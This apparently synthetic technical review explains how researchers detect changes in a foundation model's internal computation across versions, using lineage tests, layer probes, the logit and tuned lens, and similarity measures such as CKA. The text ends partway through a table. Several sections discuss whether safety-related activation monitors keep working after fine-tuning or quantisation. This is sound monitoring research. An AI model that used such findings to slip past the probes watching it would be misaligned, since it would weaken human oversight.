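# Detecting changes in internal computation between successive versions of a foundation model

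## Model versions and what it means for a computation to happen at a layer

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data so that others can use it for many tasks. The best-known ones are language models, which continue a text. A smaller and newer group, tabular foundation models, work on tables. The user supplies some rows with labels and some without, and the network predicts the missing labels without further training.

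Both kinds of developer keep publishing new versions. A version here means any saved set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that someone compares with another. A release is a version that its developer published under its own name, and a checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one point of a training run. Two versions can get the same benchmark score but compute their answers differently. To find out whether they do, researchers have to examine what each part of the network does. The part they refer to most often is the layer.

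### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Most current foundation models for text and tables are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and single cells or whole rows in a tabular one. It turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. A typical layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to the resulting numbers (the hidden units), and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original size.

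A layer adds its output to the vector it received. If hₖ is the vector after k layers and dₖ is what the next layer computes, then hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + dₖ. This running vector is called the residual stream. What layer 3 adds to it remains available to layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations, or its representation of that input. Activations differ from input to input, while weights stay fixed once training ends. The readout follows the last layer and turns the model's internal representation into an answer. A language model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then uses the softmax function to convert those scores into probabilities.

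### Three kinds of version pair

The comparisons an investigator can make depend on how the later version was trained. A descendant is a version whose training started from another version's weights, as in post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). A retrained version starts from new random weights, and may keep or change the old architecture, meaning the number, size and wiring of the layers.

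The starting weights matter because the numbering of a network's units is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units of an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. The coordinates of the residual stream can also be reordered, provided that every layer uses the same reordering. Nothing therefore makes a run from a new random start put a feature where the old run put it. A descendant starts with the old numbering, and ordinary training does not shuffle it.

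*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the numbering of hidden units survives further training. The test matches the hidden units of two models one to one by similarity, then checks whether matched units tend to have the same number. Across 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, it identified all 69 related pairs of models. One of these models, Llemma, a mathematics model, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens after Llama 2, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Its units still lined up so closely with Llama 2's that the p-value was too small to store as a 64-bit number.

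The units of Llama 2 and the original Llama, which have the same architecture, matched no better than chance. Zhu and colleagues also trained two OLMo models on the same data with the same algorithm, changing only the random initialization and the order of the data. The units did not match at any of four checkpoints, the last at 18 billion tokens, so training two models the same way is evidently not enough to make their units correspond.

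An investigator can compare a model with its descendant by subtracting one version's activations from the other's, or by reusing a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a property from one layer's activations). Subtraction is meaningless between a model and its retrained version. Comparing those two requires either a measure that doesn't depend on coordinates or a fitted translation between their activations. Subtraction and probe reuse can also fail on a descendant if someone has deliberately permuted its units to hide its origin.

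Layer numbers also stop matching when the architecture changes. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes the tabular model TabPFN 2.5 as having roughly twice as many layers as TabPFN v2, and Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, count 24 layers in TabPFN 2.5 and 12 in v2. Layer 9 is therefore near the top of the older model but below the middle of the newer one. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) numbers the layers of the next release, TabPFN-3, from 0 to 23, but these are only the blocks of the model's third stage. Earlier stages have already compressed each row of the table into a vector, whereas layer 0 of TabPFN v2 works on individual cells. Matching layers by relative depth is a common fix, but it assumes that each computation stays at the same relative depth when layers are added, which a comparison ought to test.

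The categories can also overlap. The developers of Llama 3.2-3B initialised it by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, that is, cutting parts out of it. The smaller model therefore inherited weights from the larger one, but under new layer numbers. Zhu and colleagues tested the layers of one model against the layers of the other and identified which layers of the larger model the smaller model's layers came from.

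### What version numbers leave out

The name of a release usually does not show what kind of pair it belongs to. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, the largest public registry, and found 148 different naming patterns. Only 6.64% of the names contained a version. For samples of the models with versioned names, the researchers looked for the preceding or following version from the same owner, and more than half the time they found none.

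Among the version pairs the researchers could assemble, the base model (the pretrained model a version is built on) changed in 13% of major-version pairs, such as v1 and v2, and in none of the minor ones. Weight files changed in 67% of major pairs and 48% of minor pairs. The researchers also sorted the documented changes into nine categories. Major and minor versions did not differ significantly in six of them, including architecture and training data.

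Ajibode and colleagues compared file sizes, so their figures for weight files need careful interpretation. A fine-tuned model generally takes up the same space as its predecessor, so the method misses the kind of change this report is about. It can also register a change when identical weights are saved in another numerical format. An unchanged base model is ambiguous too, because v2 could have continued from v1, or the developer could have fine-tuned both separately from the same base. In the second case, the two versions still share the base model's coordinates, which makes the separate fine-tuning less of a problem.

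A small step in version number does not mean that the later model was trained from the earlier one. In the Vicuna family of chat models, v1.5 is a fine-tune of Llama 2 and v1.1 is independent of Llama 2, so neither descends from the other. The 7B models have the same architecture, so someone subtracting their activations could not tell this from the names or layer counts. Documentation does not always settle the question either. Biloš and colleagues report that versions 1 and 1.1 of the tabular model Mitra share a 12-block structure and differ in their training mixtures, which could be true whether version 1.1 was trained further from version 1 or retrained from scratch.

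Where documentation is silent, a lineage test can sometimes fill the gap. The unit-matching test above works from weights. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, instead follow how the residual stream changes on its way up the stack. They feed 200 texts to both models and record the last token's vector at every layer. For each layer they compute three quantities:

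- the size of the layer's update relative to the vector it received, |dₖ| / |hₖ|
- how much that ratio differs from the ratio one layer below
- how far the vector has moved from its starting point, |hₖ₊₁ − h₀|

All three depend only on the lengths of vectors, so reordering the coordinates doesn't change them. The researchers standardise the values within each model, pair layers by relative depth, and average the cosine similarity over texts and layers. They count two models as related if the score is 0.5 or more.

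On 56 models from seven families, this method classified all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly. At the same threshold, REEF, an earlier method that scores the similarity of two models' activations at a single layer, classified every unrelated pair as related. The result is strong but leaves two gaps for someone comparing versions. Tang and colleagues counted any two members of a family as related, so a high score does not show which version came first. The seven families also include no case of a developer retraining the same architecture from scratch, as happened between Llama and Llama 2.

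### Three senses of "at layer k"

Even when the lineage is known, saying that a computation happens at layer 9 can mean several things. It can mean that the information becomes decodable there, so a probe recovers it from layer 9 but not from layer 8. It can mean that the model depends on the layer, so disabling it (a knockout) ruins the answer. Or it can mean that the answer is settled there, so applying the model's own readout at layer 9 or any later layer would give the final answer.

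An invented model shows how much these can differ. It has four layers and receives two tokens, a and b, each +1 or −1. The correct answer is their product. The model answers at the second token, where the residual stream has four slots: one for a copy of a (empty at first), one for b, a scratch slot and an answer slot. The readout takes the sign of the answer slot and guesses if the slot holds zero.

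Layer 1 copies a from the first token. Layer 2 computes the product and writes it into the scratch slot. Layer 3 computes the product again from a and b and writes it into the answer slot. Layer 4 adds the scratch slot to the answer slot. An MLP can compute the product as |a + b| − 1, which is zero if the copy of a is missing. This is version A. Version B is version A after further training has erased layer 3's contribution, and both versions score 100%.

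| Layer | Linear probe after this layer, A and B | Readout applied after this layer, A | Readout applied after this layer, B | Accuracy without this layer, A | Accuracy without this layer, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In version A, the answer becomes decodable at layer 2 and settles at layer 3, but only layer 1 is indispensable, even though it doesn't compute the product. (The 75% arises because no weighted sum of a and b gets more than three of the four cases right.) Each layer meets a different criterion for where the computation happens, and none is the true location.

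Version B has exactly the same probe accuracies, so an investigator who used only probes would report no change. But the answer is now fixed one layer later, and the model no longer has a backup route for computing it. Removing either layer 2 or layer 4 was harmless before, but now it reduces the model to guessing.

Released models show similar gaps. Biloš and colleagues report that in TabPFN v2, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting the class jumps from 0.47 to 0.78 at layer 9, but among the early blocks, the later layers depend most on block 0. TabICLv2, another tabular model, depends only slightly more on any one layer in its main stack than on the others. Removing any one of the 12 main blocks lowers performance by less than 3 percentage points, while forcing uniform attention in all 12 lowers it by 29.

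### What access the methods need

Decoding requires a model's activations, a knockout requires the ability to alter the computation while it runs, and applying the readout early requires the readout's weights. In practice, these methods are mostly limited to models whose weights anyone can download, and licence terms can rule out some of those. Biloš and colleagues left the 24-block TabPFN releases out of their study because the licences did not fit their open-source analysis pipeline.

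An outsider who can only query a company's API can still detect that something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Other users' requests and differences in hardware make these values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages from two periods and uses a permutation test to judge whether the difference exceeds the noise. In experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and makes much smaller changes to the weights, was harder to detect.

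They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They had no ground truth to check these against, and of the four providers they asked about earlier suspicions, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the returned tokens, not their probabilities. They look for inputs on which two output tokens are nearly tied for first place, so that a tiny change in the model changes which one ranks first.

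Greater sensitivity would not let either method identify which layer changed, because the layers affect the output only through the final vector and the readout. A change at layer 2 and a different change at layer 20 can move the final vector in the same way, and the output probabilities would then be identical.

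## Reading information out of each layer of two versions

Someone who has the weights of both versions can look inside the layers, usually starting with a linear probe at each one. The probe takes the vector x that a layer produces for an input and computes a weighted sum, w·x + b, whose sign gives the predicted class. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model. If the probe does well on new inputs, the property it was trained to detect is linearly decodable at that layer.

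### Training the probes and comparing the curves

Suppose the property is whether a request is harmful, and both versions have 24 layers.

1. Collect labelled prompts and divide them into a training set and a test set, keeping similar prompts on the same side. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share their alarming words (killing a Python process, killing a person). Each test covered a kind of prompt that was absent from the probe's training set.
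2. Run each version once on every prompt and save the residual stream after each layer, always at the same position. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which covers Llama 3 and 3.1 as well as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, uses the last input token and generates no text. Two versions would write answers of different lengths, which would make the positions hard to match.
3. At each layer, rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training prompts, then fit a logistic regression.
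4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the test set. Many studies report the AUC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5.
5. Repeat everything for the other version with the same prompts, split and settings.

The result is 48 probes and two probe curves. If the versions have the same number of layers, investigators can subtract one curve from the other. If they don't, investigators usually plot both curves against relative depth.

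Small choices in the set-up can create a difference between the curves. Chat models normally receive a prompt wrapped in a template, while base models get plain text. Tsatsos gave every version plain text so that the tokens would be identical, which meant running the chat models outside their normal format. Tsatsos also notes that, for Llama and Qwen2, the widely used Hugging Face library normalises the vector it returns for the last layer but not the others. A jump at the last layer may therefore come from the library rather than the model.

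### Reducing a curve to one layer

Researchers often reduce a curve of 24 points to a single number, which is easier to report. For a model with L layers, let aₖ be the probe's accuracy after layer k, and let a₀ be its accuracy on the vector that enters layer 1.

- The **peak layer** is the k with the highest aₖ.
- The **expected layer** is Σ k·gₖ / Σ gₖ, where gₖ = aₖ − aₖ₋₁ is the accuracy gained at layer k and both sums run from 1 to L.
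- The **threshold layer** is the first k at which aₖ reaches a chosen value, such as 90%.

In the invented four-layer model of the previous section, accuracy starts at 50% and is 75%, 100%, 100% and 100% at layers 1 to 4. The expected layer is (1·25 + 2·25) / 50 = 1.5. The threshold layer is 2 if the threshold is 90% and 1 if it is 70%. Layers 2, 3 and 4 tie for the peak.

Near-ties between layers are common in real models too, and the peak layer alone doesn't show how close the other layers came. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes probes that predict how many tokens Qwen3-4B has left to write in its answer. Their error falls through the middle third of the layers and then levels off at around 80 tokens. On such a plateau, sampling error determines which layer scores best, so the peak could move several layers between versions without any real change. An earlier study found layers 8 to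 15 most informative, and *How Much is Left?* treats the location as dependent on the set-up.

The threshold layer doesn't reflect changes in layers above the crossing, and it can shift earlier simply because accuracy has improved at every layer. For example, suppose accuracy climbs 0.3 points per layer as it approaches a 90% threshold. If the next version is 2 points more accurate at every layer, the crossing comes about seven layers sooner, even though the shape of the curve hasn't changed. Setting the threshold at a fixed share of each version's own best accuracy reduces this effect.

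The expected layer uses the whole curve, which makes it look safer. Rearranging the sums shows what it measures:

expected layer = Σ (a_L − aₖ) / (a_L − a₀), summed over k from 0 to L − 1.

The expected layer adds up how far each layer's accuracy falls short of the final layer's. A version that gains 40 points at layer 6 has the same expected layer as one that gains 20 at layer 2 and 20 at layer 10. The final layer's accuracy also strongly affects the result. If a four-layer model's accuracy is 50% at the start and then 70%, 90%, 90% and 60%, its expected layer is −6. Tenney and colleagues, who introduced the measure for the language model BERT in 2019, largely avoided such results by giving the probe for layer k all the layers up to k, so that accuracy seldom falls from one layer to the next, as it can with single-layer probes.

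Even with cumulative probes, an ordering of expected layers may not mean much. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu and colleagues (2022) re-examined the claim that BERT handles surface features, syntax and meaning in successive layers, and did not find clear support for it. Token position, the stage of the probe's training and its random seed also affected the results. It is best to show the full curves for several seeds and use the expected layer only as a summary of them.

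### Objections to probes and the replies

A probe is itself a trained model, so with enough weights and labels it might learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a fixed random label, so that "cat" might be class 3 in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Pretraining can't have taught the model the labels, so accuracy on this control task shows how well the probe memorises. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Flexible non-linear probes can score high on both, in which case their accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

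Using the same probe on both versions cancels some of this effect, but less of it when the newer version has a wider residual stream. The probe then has more weights to memorise with, which can raise its accuracy at every layer. The control task should therefore be run on both versions.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how much effort the decoding takes. Suppose a sender transmits the yes-or-no labels of 1,000 prompts to a receiver, and both already have the activations. Without a probe, each label takes 1 bit. After the first 100 labels, both sides train a probe on them and use its probabilities to compress the next batch, then retrain after each batch. A label to which the probe assigns probability 0.9 takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits. If the probe is that good after 100 labels, the total is about 237 bits. If it is at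 chance until it has trained on 500 labels, the total is about 576 bits. Final accuracy could be the same in both cases, so two versions with identical probe accuracy curves can still differ in how easily a probe learns to decode the information.

The number of labels matters in practice. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares probes that predict whether statements are true on OLMo-3, an open language model with published training checkpoints. Post-training lowered the probes' error for every number of labels tested. With a million labels, error on the 7B model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 pretraining steps to 0.151 at the end of the first pretraining stage, and was 0.111 on the released base model.

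The probe may also pick up a cue in the input that has little to do with the property. Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone. On XSTest it reached an AUC of 0.728, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the base models' probes. On OR-Bench, another set of harmless but alarming prompts and toxic ones, it reached 0.640, against 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes, so one model's probe barely beat the text-only classifier. Because the prompts don't change, the text-only score is the same for every version and can't explain a difference between their curves. But only the part of each curve above that score suggests that the probe found more than the classifier could find in the text.

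Information can also be decodable without affecting the output, as Belinkov pointed out in his 2022 review of probing. Laubrock (2026) found in *Represented but misread* that truth was decodable at or near ceiling in all the models tested, though several base models did not use it in their answers. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 models to find phrases in Latin sermons that run parallel to a given phrase. Probes ranked the candidates with a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but the models scored only 0.17 to 0.18 when prompted to do the ranking themselves.

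I think this is weak evidence that the models have knowledge they fail to use, because the probes may have relied on the position of the phrases. A baseline given only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, better than the probes, because parallel phrases tend to be next to each other. The prompts presented the candidates in random order to remove that cue, so if the probes relied on it, the two scores are for different tasks. Even a better probe couldn't show that the model uses the information. That requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

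### Frozen and refit probes

A further test with two versions uses two probes. The frozen probe is trained on the old version and applied unchanged to the new version's activations, which are standardized with the old version's means and standard deviations. The refit probe is trained from scratch on the new version, with the same prompts and at the same layer.

If the frozen probe still works, the layer still encodes the information in the same coordinates. If the frozen probe fails but the refit probe works, the information is still there in different coordinates. If both fail, a linear probe can no longer recover the information at that layer, though it may have moved to another layer or into a non-linear form. Reusing a probe requires the two versions to share a lineage.

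In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran the test on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that a model should refuse. The updates were quantisation, which stores the same weights with fewer bits, and fine-tuning with LoRA, including QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model. Across 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and random seed, the frozen probe's AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of the quantised cases and in 43% to 54% of the fine-tuned ones. Refitting the probes on 42 of the combinations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

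Duan's repair experiment is good evidence against the possibility that the refit probes just learned the task again from the labels. It fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, using pairs of activations for the same prompts and no labels, and then applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. The criterion was lenient (recovering half the lost AUC, or getting above 0.70), but for personal data, the worst-affected property, the map recovered about 92% to 102% of the loss. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs did much worse than no repair. Since the real map was fitted without labels, the distinction must have survived in the new activations.

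The results are sometimes harder to interpret. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refit probe's fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The paper explicitly does not attribute the recovered half to rotation and the other half to lost information. A linear refit probe would also score lower if the information were still present but encoded non-linearly, for example.

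Tsatsos compared each of four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with two descendants, an instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model (distillation). The frozen probe lost almost no performance on the descendants. Its AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°.

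These results can both be true because a probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector w. To see how much a rotation ought to cost, Tsatsos converts AUC into d′, the distance between the two classes' mean scores in standard deviations:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

If the classes were two equal, round Gaussian clouds and rotation by an angle θ were the only change, the frozen probe's d′ would be cos θ times the refit probe's, or 87% of it for a 30° rotation. On the distilled models it was 88% to 98%, always more than the angle predicted. Part of the rotation was probably in directions along which the prompts hardly vary, where it doesn't affect the probe. Distillation rotated directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", about as much as the safety direction. The angle between two versions' directions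 is therefore a poor substitute for testing the old probe on the new version.

Duan's and Tsatsos's results conflict less than they seem to. Duan's refusal probes, which also used XSTest, were the most stable of the four, with a large drop in only 8% of cases against 57% for personal data. Tsatsos also chose the layer that worked best on the base model, whereas Duan averaged over six fixed layers. These results suggest that whether a probe survives depends heavily on the property and the layer, and that even if a probe for one property still works, a probe for another may not.

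A probe's scores can also change while its AUC stays stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a published successor. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or at least halved. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect it. An investigator looking for internal change should therefore compare the mean and spread of the frozen probe's scores as well as its AUC.

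These studies tested only reading, so they don't show whether a steering direction still works in the new version. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, and its effect depends on how all the later layers process that vector. Laubrock cites work by Torop and colleagues (2026) in which, even within one model, steering along a direction that separates a concept well could promote the opposite behaviour. Finding out whether an old direction still works requires steering the new version with it and measuring the behaviour.

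### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe needs labels for a property that the investigator has chosen. The logit lens needs none. It is the early readout already applied to the invented model:

p_k = softmax(Norm(h_k) · W_out)

Here Norm is the model's final normalisation and W_out is the readout's matrix. The blogger nostalgebraist described the method in 2020. Researchers usually compare p_k with the final prediction by measuring the overlap between their top five tokens or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

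Training fitted W_out only to the last layer's output. An intermediate layer may hold the answer in coordinates that W_out doesn't use, and the logit lens's output is then meaningless until a later layer moves the answer into coordinates that W_out does use. In version B of the invented model, the product is in the scratch slot from layer 2 onward, but the logit lens stays at 50% until layer 4, so using the lens to date the computation would place it two layers too late.

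*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) adds a correction at each layer, applying the readout to A_k·h_k + b_k instead of h_k. Belrose and colleagues train the matrix A_k and offset b_k to minimize the KL divergence from the model's own final distribution, so the method still needs no labels. In the invented model, training would make A₂ move the scratch slot into the answer slot, and the tuned lens would give the right answer from layer 2 onward.

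The tuned lens would decode the answer at the same layer in versions A and B and so show no change, while the logit lens correctly shows that the answer reaches the readout one layer later in B. If the layer where the answer appears changes under the logit lens but not under the tuned lens, the later version most likely puts the answer into the readout's coordinates at a different layer. If it changes under both, the prediction itself probably forms at a different layer. However, the tuned lens is trained, so it raises a milder form of the worry about probes, because its learned map A_k may do some of the computation that the later layers would have done.

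### BERT before and after fine-tuning

Researchers first used this kind of comparison on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that users fine-tuned for one task at a time. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant and colleagues (2020) combined probes with similarity measures and layer ablations. They found that fine-tuning mainly changed the top layers, but how deep the changes went depended on the task. Training on dependency parsing (working out the grammatical relations in a sentence) altered most of the network, while training on question answering and textual inference had much shallower effects.

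*How Transfer Learning Impacts Linguistic Knowledge in Deep NLP Models* (Durrani et al., 2021) probed BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet for grammatical information. Before fine-tuning, this information was spread across the layers. Afterwards, it was mostly in the lower layers, and the upper layers were used for the new task. BERT retained it in higher layers than RoBERTa and XLNet did.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed a vision model for the categories of a new dataset before and after fine-tuning on it. When the new images differed a lot from the pretraining data, probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers before fine-tuning and rose steadily to the last layer afterward. Peak accuracy for the fine-tuned task can therefore move to later layers while the peaks for other properties move to earlier ones, so one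 property's curve isn't enough to show that "the computation" moved either way.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3

The same study covers two successive releases, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are vision models from Meta trained without labels. Odonnat and colleagues probed both on 18 image datasets, at eight points within every layer. The table gives accuracies for the versions with 307 million parameters. The best location is the one with the highest test accuracy, so the accuracies reported for it are slightly optimistic.

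| Dataset and location of the probe | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 datasets, output of last layer | 78.0% | 79.8% |
| Average of 18 datasets, best location for each dataset | 80.4% | 81.5% |
| Quickdraw (sketches), output of last layer | 59.6% | 61.0% |
| Quickdraw, best location | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs), output of last layer | 70.1% | 67.1% |
| iWildCam, MLP hidden units of last layer | 72.2% | 72.9% |

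On Quickdraw, DINOv3 appears to be better than the older version when the probe is at the top of the network, but the two are level at the best location. DINOv3 has as much usable information about sketches as the older version and retains more of it at the output. On iWildCam, DINOv3 is 3 points behind at one layer's output but slightly ahead at the hidden units of the same layer's MLP. The study that found "no improvement" and the study that found "a regression" could both be correct about the layer they probed.

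DINOv3's developers had reported that its classification accuracy increases smoothly towards the final layers. On Quickdraw, Odonnat and colleagues found that intermediate layers gave higher accuracy than the last layer in DINOv3 too. They also found that probing a layer other than the last helped less in models with more pretraining data, but they call this an observation, not a causal result, because the models also differ in architecture and training objective.

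### How language models use their depth

For language models, Odonnat and colleagues located the best probe at around 70% of the depth in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, averaged over 24 text classification tasks, so layers at the same relative depth don't function the same way in different families. Relative depth is a better way to match layers within a family. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps from each layer of a Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, independently trained one, and found that layers at the same relative depth mapped to each other best. The deeper model seems to spread similar steps over more layers, which gives some support to matching layers by relative depth when a new release is deeper.

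Csordás and colleagues mainly study Llama 3.1 70B solving school mathematics problems. Around the middle of the network, the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream drops sharply. At about the same depth, updates switch from mostly opposing what is already in the stream to mostly reinforcing it, and logit lens predictions begin to match the final prediction. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affects later tokens, though it still matters for the current one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper half refines a prediction using information already in the stream. The logit lens alone could not support this conclusion, because a mismatch between earlier layers and the readout would produce the same result. The conclusion is better supported because the measurements that don't use the readout change at about the same depth.

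In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) use these measurements to define effective depth in three ways: the layer where the updates switch from opposing to reinforcing, the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence drops below half its maximum, and the layer where the overlap in the top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. They apply these definitions to Qwen2.5 models and their DeepSeek-R1 distillations. The table gives the layer for the base model and then for its distilled version, on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems.

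| Model size (layers) | Switch to reinforcing | KL below half | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (28) | 16 → 16 | 22 → 1 | 23 → 23 |
| 7B (28) | 11 → 16 | 23 → 24 | 24 → 25 |
| 14B (48) | 30 → 30 | 40 → 39 | 45 → 44 |
| 32B (64) | 46 → 42 | 57 → 55 | 59 → 58 |

Hu and colleagues find no significant change in effective depth and suggest that the distilled models reason better because they write longer answers, not because they compute more per token. The table is mostly consistent with this, but it also shows that threshold summaries can be unreliable. Distillation moved the 1.5B model's effective depth from layer 22 to layer 1 by one definition and left it unchanged by the other two. The five-layer shift in the 7B model disappears on the two other datasets, where both versions switch at layer 16. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially the two based on the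 logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

Later work supports the broader finding that many layers make small and similar adjustments. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that most layers of a language model act like members of an ensemble whose contributions average out errors. A small contribution can still be useful. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reviews studies in which removing many of the middle or deeper layers did little harm, and argues that a layer's output can be partly redundant even when the computation behind it is informative.

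Training can also affect how a model uses its depth. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) examines models that gained layers during training and models that pass through the same layers repeatedly. Both kinds rely more on their later layers than conventionally trained models do, and their layer-by-layer profiles look alike. But the fully looped model is more sensitive to the order of its layers, while depth growth can produce middle blocks that tolerate some reordering. The researchers saw this difference only when they intervened on the layers.

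## Measuring how similar two versions' representations are

A probe tests only for the property an investigator chose. Similarity measures need no labels. They compare all the activations that two layers produce for the same inputs and summarise their similarity in one number.

Subtracting activations unit by unit works for comparing a model with its descendant but not with a retrained version, because the hidden neurons of different networks have no natural correspondence, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out. The layers may also have different widths, which leaves some units without a counterpart.

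### Centred kernel alignment

Relations between inputs offer a way around this. If the old version places two prompts close together and a third far away, an investigator can check whether the new version does the same without matching any units. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Its usual linear form has four steps:

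1. Run both versions on the same n inputs. Put the old layer's activations in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit, and the new layer's in Y.
2. Subtract each column's mean.
3. Compute XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each is an n × n table of dot products, which show how similar the layer makes every pair of inputs.
4. Treat each table as a list of n² numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

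This simplifies to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as one of the most widely used measures for comparing networks with different architectures and training.

CKA stays the same if the activations are rotated, reflected or all multiplied by the same non-zero number, or if the units are reordered. Adding the same vector to every input's activations doesn't change it either, because step 2 removes that vector. Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA, and Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should, because the scale of a direction is part of what training produces. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary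 most, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions.

### Four points, four measures

Three other measures treat these changes differently.

- **Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the direction in X and the direction in Y along which the inputs' values correlate most strongly, then looks for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. One common score is the average squared correlation. No invertible linear map changes it, so stretching has no effect.
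- **Procrustes distance** rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. If both matrices have Frobenius norm 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the sum of the singular values of YᵀX. It runs from 0 (identical up to rotation) to 2.
- **Cosine similarity** compares each input's old vector directly with its new one and averages over inputs. It therefore requires shared coordinates.

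Suppose a layer has two units and maps four inputs to (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each input's label is the sign of its first coordinate, and a probe trained on this layer reads that coordinate.

Rotating the points by 90 degrees turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). Both XᵀX and YᵀY have 4s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each has norm √32. The squared norm of YᵀX is also 32, so CKA is 32/32 = 1. But the frozen probe now reads −x₂, which is unrelated to the label, so it gets only two of the four points right.

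Stretching the original points threefold along the first axis gives a YᵀX with 12 and 4 on its diagonal and a YᵀY with 36 and 4. CKA is then (144 + 16) / (√32 · √1312) ≈ 0.78. No coordinate has changed sign, so the frozen probe still classifies every point correctly.

The table adds two more changes, each of which deletes one of the coordinates.

| Change | CKA | CCA | Squared Procrustes distance | Cosine similarity | Frozen probe | Refit probe |
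|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
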